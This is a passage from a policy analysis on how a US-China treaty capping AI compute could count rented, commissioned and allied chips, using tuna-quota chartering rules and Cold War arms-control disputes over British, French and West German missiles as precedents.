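A workable definition would treat the user of a chip as the company that decides which programs run on it. If someone in Brazil asks a question of a ByteDance chatbot running on rented chips, those chips would count as ByteDance's. The person in Brazil is also using them briefly, but no treaty could count chips toward the home country of every such person. The company's nationality could depend on where its ultimate parent is headquartered, the same default as for an owner.

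Counting by user also requires a rule for chips that nobody has rented. Suppose a Malaysian cluster has 100,000 H100e, of which a Chinese company has reserved 60,000 and an American company 30,000. The remaining 10,000 could count toward the owner's country until someone rents them, so that the shares always add up to the whole cluster.

But a user rule on its own would create a new loophole. If Amazon leased 1 million H100e in Virginia to Emirati companies, the American count would fall by 1 million, even though the chips would still be American-owned and on American soil. China could do the same with its own clouds. BIS's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) already required buyers to screen remote users, because a chip's location in China doesn't determine who uses it. A user rule therefore works better alongside another rule than in place of it.

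### Reserved capacity or hours used

A treaty could measure a rental by what the customer reserves or by what it uses. The second measure converts chip-hours into an average number of chips:

average H100e in use = H100e-hours in the year ÷ 8,760

A company that reserves 10,000 H100e all year but runs them 40% of the time would count as 10,000 by the first measure and 4,000 by the second. Counting hours seems fairer to the customer, and cloud companies already meter use for billing, but it favors short bursts. A company that rented 40,000 H100e for three months and nothing for the rest of the year would average 10,000 over the year, yet during those three months it could train a model four times as fast as a company with 10,000 H100e.

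A cap on what a country can train should therefore count reserved capacity in full. For customers who pay by the hour without a reservation, it could count the most compute they used in any week of the reporting period. Reservations are also easier to verify, since an inspector can compare a contract with the size of the site, while hourly records come from the cloud company and would be easier to alter.

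### Small rentals and exempt uses

Some minimum size is necessary, or the register would include every student who rents one chip for an afternoon. The US threshold would be a reasonable starting point, since it is less than 0.05% of the compute that China hosted at the end of 2025. But BIS applies it separately to each data center or group of linked data centers, so a Chinese company could rent 333 B200s at each of 50 unconnected sites, about 42,000 H100e in all, without reaching the threshold at any of them.

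BIS counts data centers as linked if their networks let them share work as a unified whole, and digital links are enough. So the 50 sites would probably count together if the company trained one model across all of them, but they might not if it ran 50 separate jobs. A treaty should add up each user's rentals across all suppliers before applying the minimum.

The drafters would also have to decide whether to count only training. A training-only rule would leave out chips that run finished products, which matter less if the cap is meant to slow the development of more dangerous models. But the same B200 can run a chatbot and train its successor within a single day, and ByteDance planned to both train and run models in Malaysia. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' workloads, according to Tan, though they have the technical means to do so.

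The US rule counts all uses except commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see. The exception applies only if the system does nothing else, and it doesn't cover anything that generates new text, images, video or software. The supplier has to report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it performed. However, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the introduction to the rule gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license, which seems to contradict the exception.

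The exemption could be worth a lot to ByteDance, whose largest product, TikTok, depends on recommendations. Such an exemption makes sense in an export control that aims to spare ordinary commerce, but it would be a mistake in a cap, because the exempt chips could be used for training as soon as a government decided to leave the treaty. To protect commercial services, the two governments could instead raise the cap by an agreed amount.

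### Resellers and commissioned models

A Chinese company can also rent through a reseller, or pay a foreign company to do the training. The US rule covers access through intermediaries, so it would still apply if a Singapore reseller passed its capacity to ByteDance. A cap could do the same by following the chain of contracts to the last company that chooses the workloads.

Commissioned training is a harder case because the foreign company actually runs the chips. The rule also applies when a customer from outside the restricted countries trains models for a Chinese company, helps train them, or provides models to one. The rule can be this broad because it only triggers a license application. A cap would also need a figure for how much compute to count as Chinese in each case. If a Japanese laboratory used 20,000 H100e to train a model and then licensed it to customers in ten countries, including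 China, it would be odd to count all 20,000 as Chinese.

The count could depend on who ordered the training. If a Chinese company pays for it and receives the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the chips would count toward China's cap while the training lasts. If a laboratory trains a model on its own account and later sells access to it, the chips would count as the laboratory's. Companies would try to present the first arrangement as the second, for instance by promising in advance to buy a license. Inspectors could check who paid before the training began and who would bear the loss if it failed.

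### Chartered boats and tuna quotas

Fisheries negotiators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) gives its members national catch quotas, and a member with few boats may charter a foreign one. Suppose a Namibian company charters a vessel that is registered in Japan and owned by a Japanese firm. The vessel is then fishing under Namibian rights.

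ICCAT's 2002 recommendation on chartering assigns the catch to the charterer, so if Namibia charters a Japanese vessel, the vessel's tuna count against Namibia's quota. The vessel may not fish on Japan's quota during the charter or work under two charters at once. Japan, as the flag state, still has to make sure the vessel obeys the rules. The governments notify the commission about the charter, including when it ends.

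A compute treaty could copy most of this. Rented chips would count only toward the tenant's country, the host would still have to admit inspectors, and both sides would report the start and end of each large rental. If only one report arrived, inspectors would know which rental to check. Malaysia would not be a party to a treaty between Washington and Beijing, though, so the Malaysian part would depend on its cooperation.

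The parallel is imperfect because ICCAT counts fish, which a boat lands once and an inspector can weigh, whereas a compute cap counts capacity that can be used again the next day. A limit on the number of boats would be a closer parallel. Still, ICCAT phased out chartering in the fishery under the most pressure, eastern bluefin tuna. A 2006 recovery plan limited charters to 60% of a country's bluefin quota in 2007, 40% in 2008 and 20% in 2009, and banned them in 2010. ICCAT's members had evidently come to doubt that assigning the catch to the right country was enough to control it.

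### What Beijing and the host countries want

China's government objected to the US rule within a day. Its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

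The objection suggests how Beijing might argue about a cap, though neither ministry was discussing one. If a rental in Malaysia is ordinary trade between a Chinese customer and a foreign supplier, China can say it has bought a service and gained no compute of its own. American negotiators would answer that any count of what China can train should include a service able to train a leading model. Their position would be stronger if they accepted the same rule for American companies that rent in the Gulf.

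The host countries have more to lose than either side tends to admit. In Malaysia, 55 of 117 approved data center projects are operating, and builders won a record $4.4 billion in data center contracts in 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to stay strong but shift toward American customers and operators without links to China. They also count 12.3 gigawatts of planned capacity with a secured electricity supply. If filled entirely with B200s, that capacity would hold about 15 million H100e, more than the United States hosted at the end of 2025. Much of it will go to ordinary computing or never be built, but the planned total is large enough that neither capped power could treat Malaysia as a minor case.

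A user rule would suit Malaysia in one respect, because the country would not have to ask for an allowance to cover foreign tenants. But it would have to identify those tenants, and the disclosure law it is drafting covers operators and imported chips, not customers. Tan expects Southeast Asian governments to resent losing revenue and having American authority extended over sites on their soil, but they would find it hard to refuse. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

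Some hosts might switch to Chinese chips. Chinese makers can spare few for export now, so this is a risk for later in the decade. A user rule would still count the compute, because it applies to Huawei and Nvidia processors alike, but the U.S. government would lose the license conditions that now let it ask who the customers are.

### Compute that Washington can switch off

If rented chips count toward China's cap, the United States can shrink China's counted stock by cutting off access to them. Suppose a treaty counted compute by user and froze China at its level at the end of 2025, about 2.8 million H100e, of which 1 million was abroad. If Washington then stopped every rental, China's count would fall to 1.8 million, leaving it with 1 million H100e of unused allowance.

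China would want to fill that gap but could not do so quickly. The 1 million is more than the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chipmakers in its whole inventory, and more than the 850,000 H200s that CNAS gave as the American limit on sales to China. Washington controls those sales too. Beijing would therefore be reluctant to accept a cap under which Washington could take away a third of its allowance.

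The United States would have its own reason to worry. Once China had filled the gap with chips at home, its total would again be 2.8 million H100e, but none of it would depend on American licenses, so Washington would lose the power to interrupt any of it. Tan makes a related point about cloud controls in general, that the United States can use them only once.

The choice of baseline date would also create bad incentives. In the months before a freeze by user, Chinese companies would gain by renting as much as they could, and the US government would gain by blocking them. The 90-day deadline in the November rule could accidentally reduce the number of rentals counted, since a count in January 2027 might include most of the existing rentals and a count in March might include very few.

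One response is to count revocable compute at a discount. This is defensible if the cap is meant to limit what each side would hold in a crisis, since Beijing could not seize a cluster in Malaysia or Japan and might lose access to it on the first day. A discount would also encourage China to rent rather than build, which some American officials might welcome because renting gives them leverage and intelligence.

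But access that ends in 90 days can still produce a model that lasts. If ByteDance had the full Aolani cluster for 90 days and ran it at 40% of its peak speed, the arithmetic would be:

90,000 × 989 trillion operations per second × 40% × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 operations

That is about 280 times the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. ByteDance would keep the finished model if it downloaded the weights before its access ended. If rented chips counted at half, Chinese companies could rent 2 million H100e for every million that counted, and use all 2 million for training. A cap on what countries can train should count rented chips in full, but only while the tenant can use them.

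The unused allowance needs a separate rule. If a Chinese company lets a contract expire, China should be free to use the allowance elsewhere, as it would be after scrapping old chips. If the US government cuts off the compute, the treaty could let China replace it at home in stages, perhaps a quarter each year, or 250,000 H100e annually in the example above. Washington could still act in an emergency, but it would know that China would gradually replace the lost compute with domestic compute the US could not switch off. The rule would also assure Beijing that the loss was temporary.

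The two governments could also limit the size of the problem by letting rentals fill only part of each cap, an idea borrowed from the bluefin plan. With a limit of 20% and a cap of 2.8 million H100e, Chinese companies could rent 560,000, a little over half of what they are thought to use abroad now. China would probably accept that only if it could make up the difference with chips of its own.

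## How the Soviet demand to count British and French nuclear forces was handled

Rules based on location, ownership or use assign each chip to a country, but they don't settle whether allies' chips should also count toward a country's cap. American and Soviet negotiators argued over a similar question about nuclear missiles from the SALT I talks until 1987. Britain and France were American allies with their own nuclear missiles, and neither took part in the talks, so the Soviet Union wanted their missiles counted on the American side. The United States never agreed, and the Soviet Union eventually signed a treaty that left those missiles out.

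### A claim attached to SALT I

The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of SALT I, froze American and Soviet strategic missile launchers for five years. Its protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces along with the treaty, set limits on missile submarines.

| | Starting level | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 656 launchers on 41 submarines | 710 launchers on 44 submarines |
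| Soviet Union | 740 launchers | 950 launchers on 62 submarines |

Either side could go above its starting level only by retiring older launchers. The 54 extra American launchers would have replaced old land-based missiles (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

On 17 May 1972, nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov said in a unilateral statement that the Soviet Union agreed to the United States and its NATO allies together having up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, including 41 American submarines. He said that if the allies added submarines beyond those in service or under construction at the signing, the Soviet Union would have the right to add the same number.

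Subtracting the American fleet from Semenov's figures leaves 9 submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. That fits Britain's four submarines and the five that France planned, each with 16 launchers. But if the United States had built up to its own limit of 710 launchers, the alliance would have had 854, which is 54 more than Semenov's figure. He claimed a right to compensation only for growth in the allied fleets, so it is unclear how the Soviet Union would have responded.

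Semenov also argued that the treaty's submarine limits only partly made up for an imbalance in how the two fleets were deployed, and wanted later talks to remove American submarine bases abroad. Moscow could therefore treat part of its higher ceiling as compensation for allied forces and bases. The American negotiator, Gerard Smith, replied on 24 May that the United States "does not accept the validity" of Semenov's arguments. Both men repeated their positions on 26 May, the day of the signing.

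The Soviet statement could not bind the United States, which had rejected it, so the Soviet Union gained no treaty right to more submarines. It apparently never acted on its claim before the agreement expired in 1977. The two statements let both sides sign without settling whether allied forces counted. That was tolerable in a five-year freeze because the allied fleets had little time to grow, but a permanent treaty would have had to settle the question.

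The issue returned in the SALT II talks. *Beyond the Bilateral* (Zubenko, 2025), a study from the PIR Center in Moscow, reports that the Soviet delegation pressed it before the 1974 Vladivostok summit and eased off once Leonid Brezhnev and Gerald Ford had agreed on the main limits. According to the study, Soviet negotiators instead took the British and French arsenals into account when calculating ceilings with the United States. Moscow could do that without asking Washington to accept responsibility for its allies.

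### How Andropov reached 162

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile, three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond by deploying 572 American missiles (108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles), starting in late 1983. It also offered talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel the deployment of its 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s.

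Soviet negotiators countered by proposing equal ceilings on missiles and bombers with ranges of 1,000 to 5,000 kilometers. Each side would cut its total from about 1,000 to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990. By the Soviet count, Britain and France already had more than 250 such weapons. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* points out that a ceiling of 300 would therefore have left the United States fewer than 50 places, which another part of the proposal barred it from filling with the new missiles.

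On 21 December 1982 Yuri Andropov, who had just succeeded Brezhnev, made a narrower offer. The Soviet Union would keep only as many medium-range missiles in Europe as Britain and France had, provided that NATO canceled the American deployment. A declassified American assessment from early 1983, the CIA's *Soviet Strategy To Derail US INF Deployment*, gives the missiles behind the figure:

- 18 French S-3 missiles on land
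- 80 French M-20 missiles on submarines
- 64 British Polaris missiles on submarines

These add up to 162. The two submarine figures total 144, the same number of launchers that Semenov had left for the allies in his statement ten years earlier.

The CIA also compared the offers. The table below uses its missile figures, and the Soviet warhead totals count three warheads for each SS-20.

| | Soviet missiles | Soviet warheads | New American missiles | British and French missiles |
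|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1983 | 493 | 979 | 0 | 162 |
| Andropov's offer | 162 | 486 | 0 | 162 |
| Reagan's zero option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 162 |

Under either proposal, the United States would have had no new missiles in Europe, and Britain and France would have kept all of theirs. The only difference was that the Soviet Union could have kept 162 more SS-20s if British and French missiles were counted.

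To reach 162, the Soviet Union would have given up 250 SS-4s and SS-5s and 81 SS-20s. Time considered the older missiles overdue for scrapping anyway. The offer covered only missiles in Europe, so the Soviet Union might have moved the surplus SS-20s east of the Urals, and trains could have brought them back within range in a day. The CIA noted Soviet hints that Moscow would destroy at least some of them. A location rule for chips has the same weakness as a missile limit that covered only Europe.

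### Missiles or warheads

A plain count of missiles ignores how many warheads each one carries, just as a plain count of chips ignores how powerful each one is. An SS-20 carried three warheads, so the 162 missiles in Andropov's proposal would have carried 486. The CIA counted only one warhead for each British and French missile.

Even counting warheads required a rule for missiles that carried more than one. The standard British Polaris carried three warheads, but they all fell around a single target, so the CIA's figure of one per missile was reasonable for counting targets but too low for counting bombs. Counting three per Polaris raises the British and French total from 162 to 290, so the number of SS-20s that would have "matched" Britain and France depended on what was counted.

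| What the two sides match | SS-20s allowed |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 162 |
| Warheads, three per Polaris | 96 |
| Warheads, one per Polaris | 54 |

In May 1983 Andropov said he would accept equality in warheads as well as missiles. Time's *Diplomacy* reports that Reagan called the move "encouraging" and that a White House official conceded it was "a well-played card". The offer brought the two governments closer on which unit to count, but Andropov still wanted to include British and French weapons, and the State Department still refused.

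### Testing the arguments

The Soviet Union argued that a British missile could destroy Moscow as thoroughly as an American one, and that Britain and the United States had promised in the same treaty to defend each other. Denis Healey, the British Labour Party's foreign affairs spokesman, put a similar argument to the government the day after Andropov's offer. According to Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, he asked why Britain planned to spend £10 billion on new Trident missiles to influence Soviet policy if it expected the Soviet Union to ignore them.

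The Soviet argument for counting British and French missiles is hard to answer, because a deterrent works only if the other side takes it into account. But Soviet planners could include those missiles in their estimate of the threat without counting them as American. In the same way, a government might worry about a data center that belongs to its rival's ally, even though the rival neither owns nor runs it.

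Britain and France replied mainly that they commanded their nuclear forces independently. France had left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 and built its own missiles. Martins describes in *The Euromissile crisis* how President Mitterrand refused to let anyone add them to NATO's total. Britain's position was more complicated because it had bought Polaris missiles from the United States under the Nassau Agreement of 1962 and assigned its submarines to NATO, except where its supreme national interests were at stake. British diplomats also told the Western European Union, a defense organization, that a second center of decision made the allied deterrent more effective.

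Britain told its allies that its missiles were a contribution to the alliance, and told Moscow that they were a national force. Both descriptions were accurate. The British force would have strengthened the American side in many possible wars, but no American president could have ordered it to fire. Under a rule that counts weapons by who controls them, the missiles would therefore have counted as British.

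London and Paris also called their forces a last resort, too small to defend all of Western Europe or to threaten a first strike. Their 162 missiles couldn't have disarmed the Soviet Union, which had well over a thousand long-range missiles in silos. But even a small force matters, and both countries were modernizing theirs. Healey claimed that Trident would have as much destructive power as all the SS-20s together.

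The more damaging objection to Andropov's offer was the claim that British and French forces couldn't protect the rest of Europe. West Germany had no nuclear weapons of its own. Under the offer, it would have faced 486 Soviet warheads with none of the new American missiles in place, and would have had to trust Britain or France to risk its own cities to defend West Germany.

Francis Pym, the British foreign secretary, made a narrower objection. He told Parliament that the Geneva talks covered land-based missiles, that both sides had excluded submarine missiles, and that Polaris was a strategic weapon. His argument would exclude 144 of the 162 missiles, leaving only the 18 French S-3s. An opposition member replied, "Oh, come on", and the distinction between strategic and intermediate-range missiles does make no difference to a city that is hit. But the Soviet Union had itself raised the allied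 submarines in the strategic talks. If it had won compensation for them there and then counted them again in Geneva, it would have been compensated twice for the same missiles.

American officials added that they couldn't bargain away weapons belonging to other countries. As a point of law this was correct but incomplete, because Washington could have promised to adjust its own forces instead:

American allowance = common ceiling − allied missiles

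If a ceiling of 300 weapons had included 250 allied ones, the United States would have been allowed 50. If France had then launched two more submarines with 16 missiles each, the American allowance would have fallen to 18. French shipbuilding would have reduced the American force, and Washington would have had no right to stop it. This practical difficulty is a better objection to counting allied weapons than the legal one.

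The last American argument was that Moscow was claiming a right to match everyone else combined. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the United States, Britain and France were to fight together, which nobody could know in advance. Soviet forces equal to those of all three countries combined would give Moscow parity if all three fought, but an advantage if any of them stayed out.

The claim also can't work as a general rule. Suppose three rivals, with forces a, b and c, each insist on having at least as much as the other two together:

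a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c, c ≥ a + b

Adding the three inequalities gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if all three have nothing. The Soviet Union could make its demand in 1982 because no other nuclear power was making the same one.

### How Moscow dropped the demand

Even before Andropov's offer, Soviet negotiators had explored a deal that gave the Soviet Union nothing for the British and French forces. In July 1982 Yuli Kvitsinsky and his American counterpart, Paul Nitze, went for a private walk in the Swiss mountains and sketched an agreement that allowed each side 75 missile launchers in Europe. Both governments turned it down.

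Kvitsinsky tried again in the autumn of 1983, with the American deployment weeks away. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reports that Andropov lowered his offer on 26 October from 162 SS-20s in Europe to about 140, and that Kvitsinsky privately suggested that Nitze propose equal reductions. NATO would cancel its 572 single-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union would remove 572 warheads, which Kvitsinsky calculated would leave it with 120 SS-20s. Since 120 SS-20s carry 360 warheads, he must have started from about 932 warheads, slightly below the CIA's earlier total of 979.

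Nitze asked whether both sides could cut 472 instead, so that the United States kept 100 missiles. Kvitsinsky answered "572 or nothing". The two met in Geneva's Botanic Garden on 13 November. Kvitsinsky said his government would accept equal cuts of 572 if Washington proposed them, and would also temporarily set aside the demand to count British and French forces.

The concession was smaller than it sounded, because the Soviet Union would have kept 120 missiles and the United States none, a result much like Andropov's public offer. But it showed that Moscow could drop the demand from the text if the numbers suited it. Nitze doubted that Washington would adopt a Soviet proposal as its own. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day.

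Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, first changed the demand and then gave it up. In January 1986 he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe. He no longer asked to keep a Soviet missile for each British or French one, but asked that Britain and France promise not to build up their arsenals and that the United States promise not to transfer missiles to other countries. According to Zubenko, he chose not to press the issue at the Reykjavik summit that October after the Americans accepted zero such missiles on both sides.

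Gorbachev continued to tie the missile deal to limits on Reagan's planned missile defenses until February 1987. In July he agreed to give up the last SS-20s in Asia, which removed the worry that they could be moved back to Europe by train. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, and the United States destroyed 846.

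Historians give different reasons for the Soviet retreat. In *Elusive Equality*, Vigil (2014) argues that Gorbachev abandoned the long Soviet pursuit of nuclear equality to get a treaty, and gives much of the credit to new ideas and personal relationships. In *The INF Treaty of 1987*, Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) stress what the Soviet Union gained. The Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head". Zubenko thinks Moscow probably demanded that British and French forces be counted more for leverage than as a realistic aim.

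These accounts fit together fairly well. The demand helped the Soviets resist the American deployment, but once the missiles were in place, insisting on it would have meant accepting the Pershing IIs. But leverage probably isn't the whole explanation, since Moscow raised the issue before the Pershing IIs existed and has raised it again long after they were gone.

### The German missiles with American warheads

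One allied weapon, West Germany's Pershing IA missile, did almost hold up the treaty. The West German air force owned 72 of these older missiles, which had a range of roughly 700 kilometers. American soldiers held the nuclear warheads and would have released them only on the US president's orders. Soviet negotiators had included the missiles in their count years earlier, and Time magazine had objected that the missiles had no nuclear warheads of their own.

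The objection could support either side, because it was odd to call the missiles purely German if they were useless as nuclear weapons without American warheads.

| Test | Country |
|---|---|
| Location | West Germany |
| Owner of the missiles | West Germany |
| Holder of the warheads | United States |
| Able to launch a nuclear strike with them | Only the two together |

The question became urgent in 1987, when the two sides extended the ban to missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometers. Soviet negotiators wanted to include West Germany's Pershing IAs, or at least their American warheads. The Americans answered that the treaty was bilateral and they would not negotiate over an ally's weapons or their existing cooperation with that ally. Many West German conservatives wanted to keep the missiles because they feared a ban would leave their country exposed to Soviet short-range weapons.

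Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter from outside the talks. On 26 August 1987 he announced that West Germany would dismantle its Pershing IA missiles, without modernizing or replacing them, once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated their own missiles under the treaty. His promise depended on both countries ratifying the treaty and keeping to its schedule. The treaty did not list the German missiles, but a protocol covered the American reentry vehicles, which carried the warheads, if an ally's unilateral decision released them from existing cooperation. West Germany had disposed of the missiles by 1991.

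The solution worked because nobody had to decide whose missiles the Pershing 1as in West Germany were. The Soviet Union got them removed, the United States kept to its principle of not bargaining over allied weapons, and West Germany made its own decision, though under heavy pressure. Kohl's conditions also ensured that West Germany would not disarm first and then see the superpowers change their minds.

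Semenov had also made a unilateral statement, but he claimed a Soviet right that depended on other countries' behavior, and the country he addressed rejected it. Kohl made a promise about property that his own government controlled. Such promises can be legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests, although no treaty contained them.

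The method works only if an ally is willing to give something up and the other side trusts a promise made outside the treaty. It was also easier to apply to 72 aging missiles than it would have been to the whole French nuclear force.

### What zero made unnecessary

Under a common ceiling, the two governments had to know how many allied missiles to subtract from the American allowance. Elimination made this unnecessary because the American and Soviet allowances were both zero, whatever Britain and France had. It also removed the dispute over whether an SS-20 counted as one missile or three warheads, since none could remain, and because the ban was worldwide, there was nowhere to keep surplus missiles.

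The Soviet Union agreed to give up all its land-based intermediate-range missiles while Britain and France kept their 162 missiles, an outcome Andropov had refused. France was not a party to the treaty, so it could legally keep its 18 land-based S-3s, which had the kind of range the treaty banned for the superpowers.

The Soviet Union could drop the demand because it still had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads outside the INF Treaty. Eliminating intermediate-range missiles made the allied forces less important partly because both superpowers were giving up only a small portion of their arsenals. If they had agreed to give up everything, the 162 British and French missiles would have mattered a great deal.

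A compute cap would be closer to Andropov's ceilings than to the INF Treaty, since neither the United States nor China would give up all its AI chips. A ban on a particular kind of training run, like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would be closer to the INF Treaty's ban on a whole class of missiles. Negotiators could apply it to each party without first counting allied chips, but an ally outside the agreement could still train the forbidden model.

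### Russia's demand since New START expired

Russia also made the demand after the Soviet Union dissolved. Negotiators did not discuss British and French forces when they drew up New START, but Russia raised them when President Obama proposed further cuts in 2013. Zubenko writes that Russia renewed the demand after both sides reached the treaty's limits in 2018, and again when Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

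New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no treaty limits on American and Russian strategic weapons. Washington called for new talks that would include China. The next day Russia's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that Russia would join them only if Britain and France did too, according to La Nación's *Rusia exige incluir a Francia y Reino Unido en nuevas negociaciones nucleares*. He called Britain and France American military allies in a self-declared nuclear alliance. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said three days later that the two countries had to take part, as Gazeta (2026) reported.

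The United States and Russia each want the other's partners included in a nuclear treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said that any such treaty must cover the United States, Russia and China. Andrei Kelin, Russia's ambassador in London, justified his government's demand by pointing to British plans to add about 60 warheads, according to RIA Novosti (2026).

The Russian argument has become stronger in one respect, because uncounted allied warheads matter more as the superpowers' limits fall. In the late 1980s Britain and France had less than 5% as many warheads as the United States. By 2025, according to independent estimates, France had about 290 and Britain about 225, together equal to roughly 14% of the American military stockpile. Those 515 warheads also equal a third of New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads a side, although this comparison is crude because some of the 515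 are in reserve.

Little has happened since. On 20 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia and the United States could not disregard the British and French arsenals in talks on strategic stability (RIA Novosti). Vedomosti (2026) quoted Ryabkov as saying that there was no bilateral dialogue at all.

A month later Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration contained no timetable, and the three leaders announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov told Interfax (2026) that he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon between either two countries or three.

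On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a Russian senator and former ambassador to France, called the demand right and fair. Vesti (2026) reported his claim that British and French arsenals had grown while Russia and the United States were cutting theirs. This is misleading, since Britain and France both made large cuts after the Cold War, and Britain did not raise its warhead ceiling until 2021.

Meshkov wants the West's nuclear forces counted together in any future reductions, which is close to what Andropov wanted. Ryabkov's demand that Britain and France join the talks is different, because they could then negotiate their own limits instead of using up part of an American one. Zubenko finds that official Russian appeals have often lacked detail, and none of these statements gives a number for the combined Western arsenal that Moscow would accept.

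## What to do about allies' compute

Russia's demand concerns weapons that Britain and France own and command themselves. A compute treaty similarly needs to distinguish chips that a capped power's allies own from chips that its own companies keep in allied countries. If Amazon fills a data center in Germany, the chips are American-owned, and the rules on location, ownership and use already decide whose cap they count toward. If Deutsche Telekom buys the chips, they belong to an allied company. Here, "allied compute" means only chips owned by allied governments or companies.

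### Who holds it

Published figures on allied compute cover single machines and announced purchases, which don't add up to national totals. The table lists some of the larger examples, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

| Country | Holder | Chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol | 5,448 | 5,400 |
| Germany | JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Jülich | 24,000 | 24,000 |
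| Japan | SoftBank, as of July 2025 | More than 10,000 | 14,000 |
| France | Mistral, an AI developer | 18,000 (planned) | 45,000 |
| South Korea | The government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | 260,000 (planned) | 650,000 |
| UAE | G42 | 100,000 a year (reported) | 250,000 a year |

The South Korean plan, which Nvidia announced in October 2025, is far larger than any of the European machines. If the buyers complete the plan, they will own more than a third as much compute as China hosted at the end of 2025.

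Owners not counted in the American or Chinese totals together held under 3 million H100e at that date. This figure includes neutral countries and some smaller American companies, so the allied total was lower. If it was 1.5 million, it would add only about 10% to the 15.6 million counted for American companies, but it would equal more than 80% of China's 1.8 million. Beijing could therefore see a major gap in the treaty where Washington saw a detail.

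The drafters would also have to decide who is an ally. Britain, France and Germany belong to NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States. No Gulf state has a mutual-defense treaty that the US Senate has approved, although several host American forces. A treaty capping compute would probably have to list the allies by name, and the UAE would be the hardest country to agree on.

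### China's side of the ledger

China has few allies to count. Its only mutual-defense treaty is with North Korea, which has very little compute. Russia is a close partner but not a formal ally, and Western sanctions have restricted its purchases of advanced chips since 2022.

A wider definition of China's allies could include the members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial, says WAICO has grown to 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. But joining an organization to discuss AI governance is weak evidence that a country would let China use its chips. Much of Malaysia's new capacity, for example, is likely to serve American customers.

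A rule that counted both sides' allies would apply the same terms to each country but favor China, because it would use up part of the American allowance and very little of China's. American negotiators could reply that the United States has more allies because more countries chose to work with it, but that wouldn't make the allies' chips any less useful to the United States.

### Six options and their precedents

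| Option | Effect on the caps | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Leave allies out | None | The INF Treaty, 1987 |
| Extra headroom | China's cap rises by the amount the allies hold at signing | Andropov's offer of 162 missiles, 1982 |
| Matched growth | China's cap rises when allied holdings rise | Semenov's SALT I statement, 1972; the Anglo-German agreement, 1935 |
| One bloc ceiling | The United States and its allies share a single cap | The British Empire's naval quota, 1922 |
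| Separate allied caps | Each ally signs and accepts its own limit | The French and Italian naval quotas, 1922 |
| A ban on transfers | Allies have no cap but cannot add to a capped power's compute | The Washington Treaty, 1922; START I, 1991 |

Leaving allies out is the easiest option to negotiate, since the United States and China would be limiting only themselves. Excluding allies was tolerable in a total ban like the INF Treaty, but under a compute cap, South Korea could buy any number of chips and rent them all to American laboratories.

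### Compensating China for allied chips

Extra headroom would let China build up to a higher cap without limiting any ally's compute. The agreement would not have to mention allies, because China could hold out for a higher cap, as Soviet negotiators did in SALT II and, according to Zubenko, again in START I.

The size of the compensation depends on what it is meant to preserve. If allies own 1.5 million H100e, matching them chip for chip would raise China's cap by 1.5 million. If the two sides had instead agreed on a ratio between their caps, they could keep it by dividing:

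extra headroom = allied compute ÷ agreed ratio

At the present ratio of roughly 9 to 1, counted by owner, China would get about 170,000 H100e. Beijing would presumably ask for the 1.5 million, and Washington would offer the 170,000.

Any fixed amount would soon be out of date. Britain and France took years to build each missile submarine, whereas the world's stock of AI chips tripled during 2025. Matched growth deals with this by adjusting China's cap as allied holdings change. The closest precedent is the agreement that Britain and Germany made in an exchange of notes in June 1935. According to NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, the German fleet could never exceed 35% of the combined tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies:

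German limit = 0.35 × (British tonnage + tonnage of the other Commonwealth members)

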